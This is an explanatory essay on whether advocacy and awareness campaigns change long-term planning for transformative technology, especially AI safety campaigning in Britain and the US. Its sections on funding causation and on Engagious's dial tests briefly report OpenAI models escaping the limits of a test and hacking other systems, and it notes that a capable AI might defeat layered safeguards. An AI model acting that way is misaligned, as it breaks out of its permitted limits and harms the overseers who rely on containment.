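# Do advocacy and awareness campaigns change how governments and companies plan for transformative technology?

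## What would count as a campaign changing a long-term plan?

Advocacy and awareness campaigns about transformative technology try to get governments and companies to prepare, years or decades ahead, for inventions that could reshape economies, security or society. Activists, think tanks and futurists (people who study possible futures professionally) run them. Past campaigns concerned nuclear power, genetically modified crops and the gases that damage the ozone layer, and since 2023 many have concerned advanced AI. Scholars disagree widely about how much these campaigns achieve, partly because they disagree about which outcomes count.

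Two British events from the autumn of 2026 illustrate the difference. In September the Labour MP John McDonnell signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual work. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers signed the letter and that the government did not support the bill. Six weeks later the Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, a public body that tests frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time), and £165 million for an initiative against biological threats (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

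By signing the letter, McDonnell made his position public but did not bind anyone. The Treasury's money pays for staff and tests. The order of events does not show that the letter caused the funding, because Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported £240 million for the same institute in June 2025, more than a year before anyone signed.

### The main terms

A transformative technology is one that people expect to change economies, security or society on the scale of industrialisation. Long-term planning means decisions that a government or company makes now, backed by money, rules or organisation, about conditions it expects years or decades ahead. A budget for a laboratory that will open in 2032 meets this definition, but a minister's speech about 2050 does not.

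An awareness campaign is an organised effort to get more people to know or care about an issue, whether or not it asks for a specific policy. Advocacy is an organised effort to get a named decision-maker to take a specific step. Many groups do both. ControlAI, the nonprofit that published the September letter, gives the public tools for writing to politicians and journalists, and it also drafted the superintelligence bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. An inside strategy means persuading officials or executives directly, while an outside strategy means pressing them through the public, the media, protest or elections.

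Salience is how much an issue matters to people when nobody prompts them, as distinct from what they tell pollsters who ask about it. A focusing event is a sudden, visible event, such as an accident, that pushes an issue up the agenda. A policy window is a short period when a decision becomes possible because a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide.

Opportunities to change policy can disappear. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone contrasts the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023 with its successor in Paris in early 2025, where US Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. She recommends, among other things, drafting rules that no government would pass today and keeping them ready for the next incident.

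### Five stages of change

A campaign's results can fall into any of five stages:

- Attention: the public, journalists or officials notice the issue. American environmentalists won it for global warming with the help of a former vice president's Oscar-winning film, as Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt recount in the Stanford Social Innovation Review.
- Stated position: a decision-maker takes a public line. In September 2026 Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.
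- Formal plan: an organisation sets out what it intends to do. The British government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025.
- Binding rule or committed money: a law obliges someone to act, or a budget pays for it. In June 2025 the department responsible for that plan received £2 billion to carry it out.
- Persistence: the rule or the money survives after attention fades. US permits for trading sulphur dioxide emissions outlasted strong early opposition.

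Decisions do not always go through these stages in order. Civil servants can win funds for a laboratory the public has never heard of, and a plan can go years without a budget. The stages differ mainly in how hard they are to reverse. Repealing a law takes a vote, while a prime minister can simply stop using a phrase. By that standard, a company's voluntary commitment, a public promise that no law obliges it to keep, counts as a stated position until the company backs it with staff, money or internal rules.

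Sociologists who study protest make similar distinctions. In *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010) divide law-making into setting the agenda, writing the content, passing the bill and implementing it. They conclude from the research they review that protest has the most influence when the agenda is being set, so a movement's skill at winning attention is weak evidence that it can also shape a law.

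They also warn against judging a movement only by whether it got what it demanded, because a group with far-reaching goals can miss them and still win substantial benefits for the people it represents. The superintelligence bill may be such a case. Private members' bills very rarely become law, and ministers refused to back this one. But Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that ministers were "exploring" narrower national security measures. If they adopt one, the campaign could have had an effect without achieving its aim.

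The fifth stage matters because governments sometimes concede to restore calm. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni, 1998) discusses Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward's thesis that American authorities expanded welfare during periods of unrest and usually withdrew the concessions once the unrest subsided. Two decades of follow-up studies did not settle whether they were right. Laws can also erode gradually. The US Tax Reform Act of 1986 seemed momentous when it passed, but Congress undid it over the following years.

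*The Cultural Impacts of Social Movements* (Amenta and Polletta, 2019) argues that the most important effects of movements are often cultural, such as shifts in public opinion. Those shifts may take decades to affect laws or budgets, which is a serious objection to measuring campaigns by them. This is a good reason not to dismiss a young campaign as worthless, but a weaker reason to credit it with changing a plan, because the plan stays the same until the cultural shift affects a decision.

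### Why credit is hard to assign

A campaign's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, and several features of politics make it hard to guess.

The same events often drive both the campaign and the policy. Giugni's example is East Germany in 1989, where Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union and cracks in the Communist alliance had weakened the regime. In January, 150 to 200 people took part in a demonstration in Leipzig, and from mid-October the Monday marches drew between 110,000 and 450,000. The marches seem the obvious cause of the regime's fall, but they would probably never have grown so large without the reforms and the cracks in the alliance.

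The British funding of October 2026 poses the same puzzle on a smaller scale. In July several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter sent to the AI minister a week before the campaigners published theirs, lists that incident first among its concerns. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* also gives security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models as background to the new money. If the incidents alarmed both backbenchers and the Treasury, signatures and spending would have risen together even if no minister had read the campaigners' letter.

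Campaigners also supply much of the evidence about their own campaigns. In *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, Andrea (2026) writes that "our work led to" a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. That may be true, but an organisation that needs donors is badly placed to judge what a committee would have done without its campaign. Assessments by allies have a related weakness. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza, who disclosed a tie to ControlAI, compared the group's recruitment of British lawmakers with eight other campaigns. All eight were well known and relatively successful, so the comparison is informative about speed but not about how often such campaigns fail.

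Decision-makers have reasons to misreport what influenced them. A minister who gave in to a lobbyist may claim to have decided independently, and one who needs a movement's votes may credit it with a decision civil servants made months earlier. British departments publish their ministers' meetings, but lgonza notes that no comparable data exist for MPs' meetings, for special advisers (ministers' political appointees) or for informal contacts. Companies' reasons for changing their plans are no easier to establish. In 1995 Shell abandoned its plan for disposing of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation in the North Sea, within weeks of a Greenpeace boycott that cut its sales. Even in a case this clear, Giugni would not rule out in advance that a third party, such as a politician, had changed the company's mind.

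Finally, failed campaigns leave few records, because groups that win write up their victories and groups that run out of money close their websites. Amenta and colleagues point out that most research covers the largest movements. It usually finds that those movements had influence, but this doesn't show whether a typical movement has any. Teles and Schmitt think that even well-designed and well-funded efforts usually fall short of their more modest goals. They compare two huge American campaigns that used similar methods. One ended in the health care reform of 2010. The other sought a cap on carbon emissions with tradable permits, and its bill never reached the Senate floor. They suggest that the difference in outcome may have been mainly luck.

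### A worked example

Take a hypothetical law that has a 20% chance of passing without a campaign and a 30% chance with one. The campaign's effect is the difference between the two:

30% − 20% = 10 percentage points

In a hypothetical case, campaigns run in 100 identical parliaments and 30 pass the law. Twenty of the 30 would have passed it anyway, and ten pass it because of the campaign. The campaign therefore raises the chance of passage by half, from 20% to 30%. But when any one of these parliaments passes the law, there is a two in three chance that it would have done so without the campaign.

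If a campaign raises a law's chance of passing from 20% to 30%, it deserves credit for 10 percentage points, even if the law passes. Crediting it with 80 points would treat passage as certain once the campaign began, when the law still had a 70% chance of failing. The campaign is equally useful in the 70 out of 100 parliaments where the law fails, so losing campaigners deserve the same credit as winning ones.

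How much credit a campaign deserves depends heavily on how likely the law was to pass without it. Suppose a campaign raises a more obscure law's chance of passing from 2% to 12%. The effect is again 10 points, but now, if the law passes, the odds are five to one that it would have failed without the campaign. Campaigners who win something nobody else was about to do have a much stronger claim to credit than those who join a cause that was already gaining support.

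These odds hold only if the campaign never causes the defeat of a law that would otherwise have passed. Campaigns can provoke counter-mobilisation, which is organised opposition such as industry lobbying or election spending. If the campaign wins the law in 15 parliaments but provokes opposition that defeats it in 5 others where it would have passed, 30 still pass it and the net effect is still 10 points. However, only 15 of those 30 would have passed it without the campaign, so the odds fall to even.

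### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have to estimate these percentages for real campaigns, and Teles and Schmitt doubt that they can do so precisely. In their view, the tools that foundations use to evaluate clinics or job training, including controlled experiments, are almost useless for advocacy because opponents adapt and circumstances change abruptly. They would rely instead on the trained judgement of people who know the politics of the issue. Their argument is persuasive for a whole campaign, which happens once, but less so for the steps within it, some of which campaigners repeat hundreds of times.

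In a randomised field experiment, researchers randomly choose who receives an intervention, such as which legislators get a briefing, and then compare what the two groups do. Because the groups were chosen at random, a difference larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the briefing. The method suits small, frequent acts such as a signature or a vote, but researchers can't randomly assign a national law or wait 20 years to see whether a plan lasts. Legislators also talk to one another, which can make the difference between the groups harder to detect.

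A survey experiment randomly assigns respondents to read either a warning about a technology or something neutral, then asks everyone the same questions. It is cheap and good for learning which arguments change answers. But people answer minutes after reading, about an issue the survey has just brought to their attention, so their answers are weak evidence of the issue's salience and weaker evidence of what a government will do.

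Sometimes chance, rather than a researcher, determines which places are exposed to a campaign. If rain keeps people away from rallies in some cities but not in others, researchers can use this natural experiment to estimate the effect of rallies by comparing later politics in the wet and dry cities. This lets them study real events on a scale they could not stage themselves, provided that the rain affected later politics only through the rallies.

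Time series, which are repeated measurements of press coverage, spending or votes, are most useful for ruling out causes. For example, the £240 million of June 2025 cannot be a result of the letter of September 2026. Time series are much weaker evidence of what did cause a change, because if a campaign begins in the same month as an accident, their effects can't be told apart in the figures.

Researchers can also compare cases, ideally including failures. The sociologist William Gamson studied 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945 and found that groups with a single demand did better than groups with several. Giugni reports that several reanalyses confirmed Gamson's main findings at least in part, while another cast serious doubt on them and pointed to the wider political context. Results can also differ between countries. Violent strikes succeeded less often than peaceful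 ones in Italy between 1878 and 1903, but a study of French strikes found the opposite. With a few dozen cases and many differences between them, it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

The remaining method is to trace a single decision through drafts, minutes, emails and interviews to establish who proposed what and when. A claim of influence fails if the minutes show that officials had decided before the campaigners got involved. Tracing can also confirm a contribution, as with ControlAI's authorship of the superintelligence bill. The method depends on records that participants chose to keep and on their recollections, which may be biased in their own favor. Proof that a campaigner wrote a clause also does not show whether someone else would have written a similar one.

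## Why do institutions put off long-term planning, and how do campaigners try to overcome that?

Long-term plans usually cost money early and bring benefits late, often after the people who approved them have left office. Researchers have found several reasons why governments and companies put such plans off. When campaigners choose a strategy, they are in effect guessing which of those reasons matters most.

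### Why voters give little credit for prevention

The best-known evidence comes from natural disasters in the United States. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined federal spending records, disaster damage and presidential election results for more than 3,000 counties from 1988 to 2004. They separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control. They then compared each county with itself in other years, adjusting for national swings in the vote, to see whether the president's party gained votes when a county received more of either kind of spending.

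When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote there, while preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Federal budgets followed the same pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year for relief and $195 million for preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

Yet preparedness was a very good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more preparedness spending over two presidential terms cut damage in the next term by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47.0 billion a term and preparedness spending over two terms averaged $670 million, so each extra dollar saved about

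(0.00105 × $47.0 billion) ÷ (0.01 × $670 million) ≈ $7.37

The saving over all later terms comes to about $15, assuming 4% annual interest and defences that lose 6% of their value a year. These figures are averages over past projects, so the next dollar would save less if officials had already picked the most urgent ones.

Voters seem to respond to who gets the money rather than how soon the benefits arrive, despite the word "myopic" in the paper's title. Even preparedness projects that began and ended within a single presidential term won no votes. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief that benefited a whole area, such as debris removal. This is awkward for campaigners who hope to make the public care more about the distant future, because testing AI models for dangerous abilities is also a collective good that involves no direct payments to individuals.

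Politicians may also underestimate their voters. *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative's summary of research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically but wrongly think the public cares more about help after a disaster. The two findings are compatible, since people can favour preparedness without voting on it. But if legislators are partly mistaken about public opinion, a campaign can correct them much more easily than it can change how people vote.

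### When governments invest anyway

Governments sometimes impose costs now for gains decades later. *The Politics of When* (Jacobs, 2008) compares pension reforms in the United States and Britain, two countries that expected an ageing population to strain their finances. In 1977 Congress enacted the largest peacetime tax increase in American history up to then. It cost more than 0.4% of GDP a year at first, and planners expected it to keep benefits level until 2029 without another tax rise. Margaret Thatcher's 1986 reform cut British pensions much more deeply but postponed most of the losses, with some cuts taking full effect only in 2010.

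Fear of voters cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain did not invest more than the United States even though Thatcher had a large, disciplined majority in a centralised system and American opponents of the tax had many chances to block it. Jacobs argues that electoral safety allows a government to act but does not determine what it does. Organised interests, such as employers, do look decades ahead, but they would rather push the cost of a problem onto somebody else than pay to solve it. They accept an investment mainly when political institutions stop them from shifting the cost.

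Jacobs extended the argument to four countries in *Governing for the Long Term*. According to Boston's (2014) summary of this work in *Governing for the Future*, governments are most likely to invest for the long term when voters are fairly unlikely to punish them, when political elites agree that the policy will bring benefits and is unlikely to fail, and when well-organised groups find the investment acceptable given their alternatives.

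These conditions come from pensions, where officials can count the people who will retire in 30 years. Nobody can project the effects of advanced AI nearly as well, so it is harder to agree that a policy will bring benefits. Boston adds that even the most far-sighted leaders cannot bind their successors.

### Earnings targets

Executives face similar pressure from investors. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed and interviewed more than 400 executives, and 78% admitted to sacrificing long-term value to smooth earnings. An extended version, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (2006), reports what executives would do to meet an earnings target. 80% would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55.3% would delay a new project even if the delay lost value.

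The executives also considered a company whose capital costs 12% and which could start a project that returns 16%. The project would take 10 cents off that quarter's earnings per share. They put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still meet analysts' forecasts, but at 59% if losing the 10 cents would make it miss them. One executive said in an interview that his firm had taken up only two of four very valuable long-term projects because the finance chief worried about the next few quarters.

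Only 10.4% of those approached responded, and the survey measured what executives said they would do. It also dates from 2003, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Private companies in the sample paid more attention to cash flow than listed ones, so a privately owned AI developer may feel less of this pressure, though it can still have good reasons to hurry.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Institutions that are willing to plan may not know what to plan for. The British scholar David Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," in a passage quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time the need is plain, he argued, change has become expensive and slow. His example was the car, whose design was still easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution. Once the harm was clear, many people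 had an interest in keeping things as they were.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* checks this dilemma against about forty years of regulation and finds it real but not crippling. New products often do harm in familiar ways, so regulators who understand a pollutant's chemistry can control it even if the factory that emits it is new. Nuclear power and aviation are harder to analyse, but competent organisations run them, the risks are concentrated in relatively few facilities or standard designs, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. The worst cases involve newly discovered kinds of harm, risks that depend on how people respond to an invention, and capabilities that are diffuse and poorly defined.

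General-purpose AI has most of the features of the worst cases, but it resembles nuclear power in one helpful respect, because only a few companies train the most capable models. Collingridge's argument supports both campaigners who want early rules, on the grounds that they will be hard to impose later, and sceptics who emphasise how little anyone knows now.

### Fear of falling behind

Even governments and companies that know what caution requires may hesitate to act on it alone. Whittlestone lists a growing sense of competition among the possible reasons governments lost interest in AI safety after 2023. In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht says fear of losing a race to China is one of the things that make safety rules politically risky for American politicians.

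In a hypothetical example, two companies, A and B, each decide whether to test a new model for six more months or release it now. The first number in each cell is A's gain, and the second is B's.

| | B tests | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gains more by releasing, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B tests, and 2 instead of 1 if B releases. B is in the same position, so both release and get 2, although each would get 3 if both tested. A promise to test does not help, because each company gains by breaking it, so they need a rule that someone enforces.

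Suppose instead that customers distrust an untested model, so that a company that releases alone gains only 2.5. Each company then prefers to test if it expects the other to test, so a believable promise may be enough. Much of the disagreement about whether voluntary commitments can work is over which of these situations the AI industry is in.

### Policy windows and ready drafts

The American political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments suddenly act on issues they have long ignored. In his 1984 book, as DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it, he described three separate streams of activity. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem they should fix. In the policy stream, specialists work out solutions, usually slowly. The politics stream includes elections, changes of personnel and the national mood. A policy window opens when the three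 streams come together.

Someone has to connect problems, policy proposals and politics, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*, quote his definition of them as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas". Many campaigners see themselves in this role, and their training materials teach the model. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* says that an opportunity for policy change closes when the crisis passes, key people leave, the problem appears to have been solved, or no single alternative emerges. The last of these is a risk for a movement whose members favour rival bills.

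Campaigners conclude that they should write their proposals before the window opens, because a draft can take years and a crisis may hold attention for only weeks. Whittlestone advises keeping drafts ready for this reason. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws, wrote a model bill that would require licences for advanced AI and discussed it with congressional staff in case a crisis created demand for it.

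Kingdon's model is better at explaining decisions afterwards than at predicting them. According to Cairney's *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (2017), most scholars apply it superficially, without connecting its concepts to their results. In Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), an idea that reaches the agenda is adopted only if policymakers choose it over its competitors.

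Policy drafts can also go out of date. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would be unworkable now, as would rules that apply above a fixed amount of training computation. He also doubts that campaigners should count on a warning, because AI could go well until the first serious accident, which might be a catastrophe. Drafts are therefore most useful when they set up powers that officials can adapt, such as the power to require incident reports, rather than rules tied to one year's technology.

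### What each strategy needs to work

Every strategy relies on a series of steps, and its chance of success is the product of the chances of each step. If a campaign needs four things to happen in turn, and each has a 70% chance once the previous one has happened, the campaign succeeds 0.7⁴ ≈ 24% of the time. Campaigners therefore benefit most from knowing which step of a strategy is weakest.

**Private briefings** are supposed to give decision-makers reasons to expect a policy to bring benefits. To act on a briefing, an official has to agree to meet, trust the briefer, accept the argument and have the power to act. Leicht thinks the first two steps were easy in 2023, when politicians admitted that they did not understand AI and welcomed anyone who could explain it. By 2025 many thought they understood it. They could also look up which side an expert had taken over SB 1047, a Californian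 AI safety bill that had divided the industry. Trust is now the step most likely to fail, at least in the United States. Field experiments can test whether briefings change what lawmakers do.

Campaigners also have to deal with where power lies, which varies by country. In *The invisible side of AI governance*, Charbel-Raphael, who co-founded the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, argues that two or three people in France's executive matter more for AI than the whole parliament. A campaigner who annoys one of them by lecturing has few others to try. He therefore prefers to help officials with their own work first and raise his concerns once they trust him. He admits that this approach risks turning him into a sycophant. A reader of his essay raised another risk, that a bad private briefing goes uncorrected because nobody else sees it.

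**Placing trained staff in government** makes up for a lack of expertise inside institutions. Training programmes prepare people for jobs in ministries, legislators' offices and AI institutes. The recruits have to get relevant work, stay long enough to gain authority and have superiors who want their advice. The last condition is the least certain, because officials serve whoever wins the next election. A specialist on AI accidents can be very useful to one minister but be given other work under the next.

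**Scenarios and forecasts** respond to the Collingridge dilemma by making possible harms concrete while the technology is still easy to change. Readers have to find the account plausible, connect it to a decision they control, and choose an action that makes sense even if the details turn out wrong. Charbel-Raphael considers *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress, the strongest example of influential research on the subject, but he calls it a strong exception. The largest gap is probably between believing a forecast and acting on it, since an official can find a scenario convincing but lack the budget or legal power to respond. If a forecast names a year and the predicted events don't happen by then, opponents can also cite the error.

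**Open letters and expert statements** can address both uncertainty and competition. Many signatures suggest that experts agree, and rivals who sign together signal that each would accept limits if the others did. A letter affects a plan only if journalists report it, officials take it as the view of the field, and somebody with authority responds. Charbel-Raphael sees the last step as the problem, because people with power generally cannot sign statements, and the legislators who can sign are often unable to act.

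Experts can also contradict one another in public. A reader replying to Leicht quoted a history of the American debate over banning nuclear tests. Scientists who favoured a ban relied on their expertise, but equally qualified scientists then questioned whether a ban was feasible or worthwhile. According to that history, the dispute weakened both the ban as an arms control measure and the public's belief that scientists were objective.

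Campaigners use **mass media and books** to overcome voters' indifference. The best-known recent example is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. For this to work, people have to encounter the message, believe it, rank it above their other concerns and let politicians know. Leicht argues that the ranking step is where it fails. Americans told pollsters that they supported AI safety rules, but hardly mentioned the subject when asked to name their priorities. His evidence dates from early 2025. By 2026, ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* described AI as a far more salient issue than six months before, with protests against data centres spreading across the country.

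Public messages may also miss the people they are meant for. CeSIA found that most of the likes on its LinkedIn posts came from people already in its community. Charbel-Raphael concludes that CeSIA had so far reached policymakers only through direct messages.

**Protest** is meant to make doing nothing politically risky. For it to work, enough people have to turn up, the media have to cover them, and officials have to conclude that many others feel the same way. Leicht considers that conclusion the most important step. He argues that a politician does not much want the votes of 5,000 marchers but may respond to a wider mood that they seem to represent. If the marchers look unrepresentative or frightening, officials won't draw that conclusion. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat attributed to a member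 of the protest group Stop AI. Stop AI and another protest group, PauseAI, both condemned violence. Earlier movements against nuclear power and other technologies offer much better evidence on what protest achieves.

**Election spending** relies on politicians' fear of losing office. To change policy, donors have to change the result of a race, or convince candidates that they could, and the winners then have to vote differently on the issue. A candidate who accepts help from a safety group may have already agreed with it, in which case the money helps elect them without changing their views. Spending also encourages opponents to spend, and AI companies have much more money than the groups that want to regulate them.

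**Pressure on companies** can come from customers, employees, investors or the press. It works if the company expects the damage to cost more than the change, and if it keeps its promise once attention moves on. Earnings targets can help campaigners, because executives notice a boycott that hurts this quarter's sales. Competition makes success harder, because a company that would lose customers to a rival by delaying a model has a reason to make promises that require little change. PauseAI's campaign against Google DeepMind drew national headlines in Britain in 2025, but the company still has to decide that keeping its commitments would cost less than more bad press.

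### Inside or outside?

In the first of two 2025 essays, Leicht argues that the old inside strategy has stopped working and that politicians have no strong reason to put AI safety first. But in the second, he argues that a popular AI safety movement would probably do more harm than good.

Leicht's reasons are mostly about what movements can and cannot do. People join a movement for a vague idea and a specific demand, and they tend to see a change of demand as betrayal, but AI policy needs demands that change with the technology. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but no similar number shows whether AI is becoming safer. He therefore expects a movement to get stuck on outdated proposals, or to drift towards more popular causes such as jobs and the environment.

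In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike out a ban on state AI laws. Leicht credits opposition that looked spontaneous, voiced by figures such as the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. He thinks supporters of the ban could have dismissed this opposition as bought if AI safety donors had organised it. He concedes in a footnote that PauseAI took part but says its contribution was tiny next to Bannon's. The vote shows that opposition can win without a mass safety movement, though it might also have won with a visible one.

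Leicht prefers narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency. He admires Encode, a youth organisation that made progress on AI by working on legislation against child sexual abuse material. Artists could campaign on copyright in the same way, and workers on jobs.

Outside campaigners object on both principle and tactics. One reader replied to Leicht, "How dare you?", arguing that people whose children's future is at stake have a right to an opinion and to rally their neighbours. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* cites polls in which 77% of Americans had little or no trust in businesses and government to use AI responsibly. On this view, others will direct this existing public feeling if safety campaigners do not help to direct it.

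Charbel-Raphael, who has worked both inside and outside institutions, mostly defends inside work. But he takes seriously a warning from Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, the group behind the letter to Burnham, against measuring success by how often official documents adopt his wording. Officials adopt language that is already acceptable, so an adviser who pursues adoption may have been influenced by institutions instead of influencing them. Charbel-Raphael in turn complains that outside campaigners, by aiming for a moratorium, neglect less demanding measures that could pass, such as mandatory incident reports.

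A technical disagreement lies behind this. Many insiders hope that several imperfect safeguards will together be reliable. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangers and fail independently, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. But if a very capable AI system could use the same skills to defeat all three, the failures are not independent, and the combined miss rate could be close to 10%. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same kind would then help little. People who expect such failures have good reason to think that incremental reforms would not solve the problem, even if they are likely to pass.

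Whittlestone recommends that advocates work on several fronts. They can try to raise political interest, and they can also work within the current level of interest by looking for measures that serve a government's other goals, such as AI tools for developing vaccines or preparation for cyberattacks on infrastructure. She insists that the overlap be genuine. Leicht is harsher, arguing that renaming "AI safety" as "AI security" will convince nobody unless advocates give up some of their old demands. Whittlestone's apparent compromise does not answer Leicht's main worry that a clumsy outside campaign damages the inside one.

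### Research or advocacy?

A related dispute is over how donors divide money between research and advocacy. The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 because it could not raise enough money to continue. In two years its staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers, and three offices had accepted its edits to their bills. Its executive director argued that donors gave too little to advocacy relative to research. He estimated that three people were researching American AI governance for every one advocating it. In his view, the main problem was now AI companies' incentives to release products too early, rather than ignorance, and changing those incentives would take political effort.

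He also estimated that an average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. If that is roughly right, additional reports will not reach Congress unless somebody condenses and delivers them. A former colleague of his very roughly estimated from public grants that less than 3% of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy. The colleague's plausible range was 1% to 15%, which is wide partly because donors do not disclose every grant.

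Donors have reason to be cautious, because bad advocacy can make an issue partisan or lock in a poor law, while failed research wastes only the grant. The centre's supporters reply that AI will become partisan regardless. Some people familiar with the funding decisions blamed the centre itself, which had hired too quickly and lost two founding team members early over disagreements about direction. Its closure is therefore weak evidence that donors are biased against advocacy in general. When asked whether the centre had made a difference, the former colleague said nobody really knew.

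## Does public awareness change opinion, and does opinion change policy?

A campaign that works through the public has to change what people think, and officials then have to act differently as a result. Recent experiments give fairly good evidence on how people respond to messages about AI. The evidence on how officials respond to the public is older, mostly American and much more disputed.

### Which warnings make people act

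Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, wanted to know why so few people who worry about AI act on that concern. Its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, described an experiment that would randomly assign people to one of eight conditions, featuring harms such as job losses, surveillance, AI warfare and extinction. The researchers would then record people's stated intentions and small real actions, such as signing a petition.

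The March 2026 trial covered 3,467 British adults. Social Change Lab preregistered it, committing to an analysis plan in advance. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder on the forum LessWrong, gives the main results. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

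A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the index rates each harm against the most effective one. If so, the scores only rank the harms, and a score of 14 does not mean that 14% of readers took action. Small gaps between scores may also be noise. If the trial kept its eight planned conditions and made them equal in size, each had about 433 people, and two groups' signing rates could differ by nearly six percentage points by chance. The gap between the environment and extinction is probably too wide to be noise.

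Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to feel angry, and those who get angry about AI may have been more willing to act before they read anything.

An earlier test on 1,063 people agrees about extinction but not about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The LessWrong essay summarises their explanations: people push away thoughts of their own death, they find exponential change hard to imagine, and a story in which everyone dies has nobody to rescue. All three are plausible, but a ranking of messages can't show which of them is right. (Extinction warnings do not seem to make people care less about present harms, according to a University of Zurich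 study that Neuroscience News describes.)

How a campaigner tells a story matters as well as its subject. In an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, every story about AI harm raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it significantly more than statistical ones. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* attributes the difference to how vivid readers found the stories. Extinction is hard to present this way, which may partly explain its low score.

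Events can make a warning more believable. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The first script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script described how an OpenAI model had escaped the limits of a test that summer and hacked other systems. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the second script had a "sizable persuasive effect".

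Engagious did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and it changed other passages between the rounds, so the incident may not explain all of the difference. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies, including incident reports and federal testing of AI systems, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. This suggests that campaigners may not need to convince people about catastrophe first.

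The LessWrong essay argues that behaviour outside surveys follows the same pattern. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people. In the same period, a petition against a data centre in one small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. The comparison is suggestive, but the two campaigns had very different targets. Nobody in London could have granted a worldwide pause, but a town can refuse permission for a building, so people may have signed the petition partly because they thought it could work.

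### How long the effects last

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a message's effects last. In the autumn of 2024, the researchers recruited 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician, who predicted that AI and automation would bring prosperity, job losses or a mixture of the two, while a control group read nothing. The researchers followed up with participants a couple of months later.

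In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6. These are respectable effects for three paragraphs of text. However, the pessimistic statement had no significant effect on people's willingness to sign a petition, and the other two reduced it by 3 to 3.5 points.

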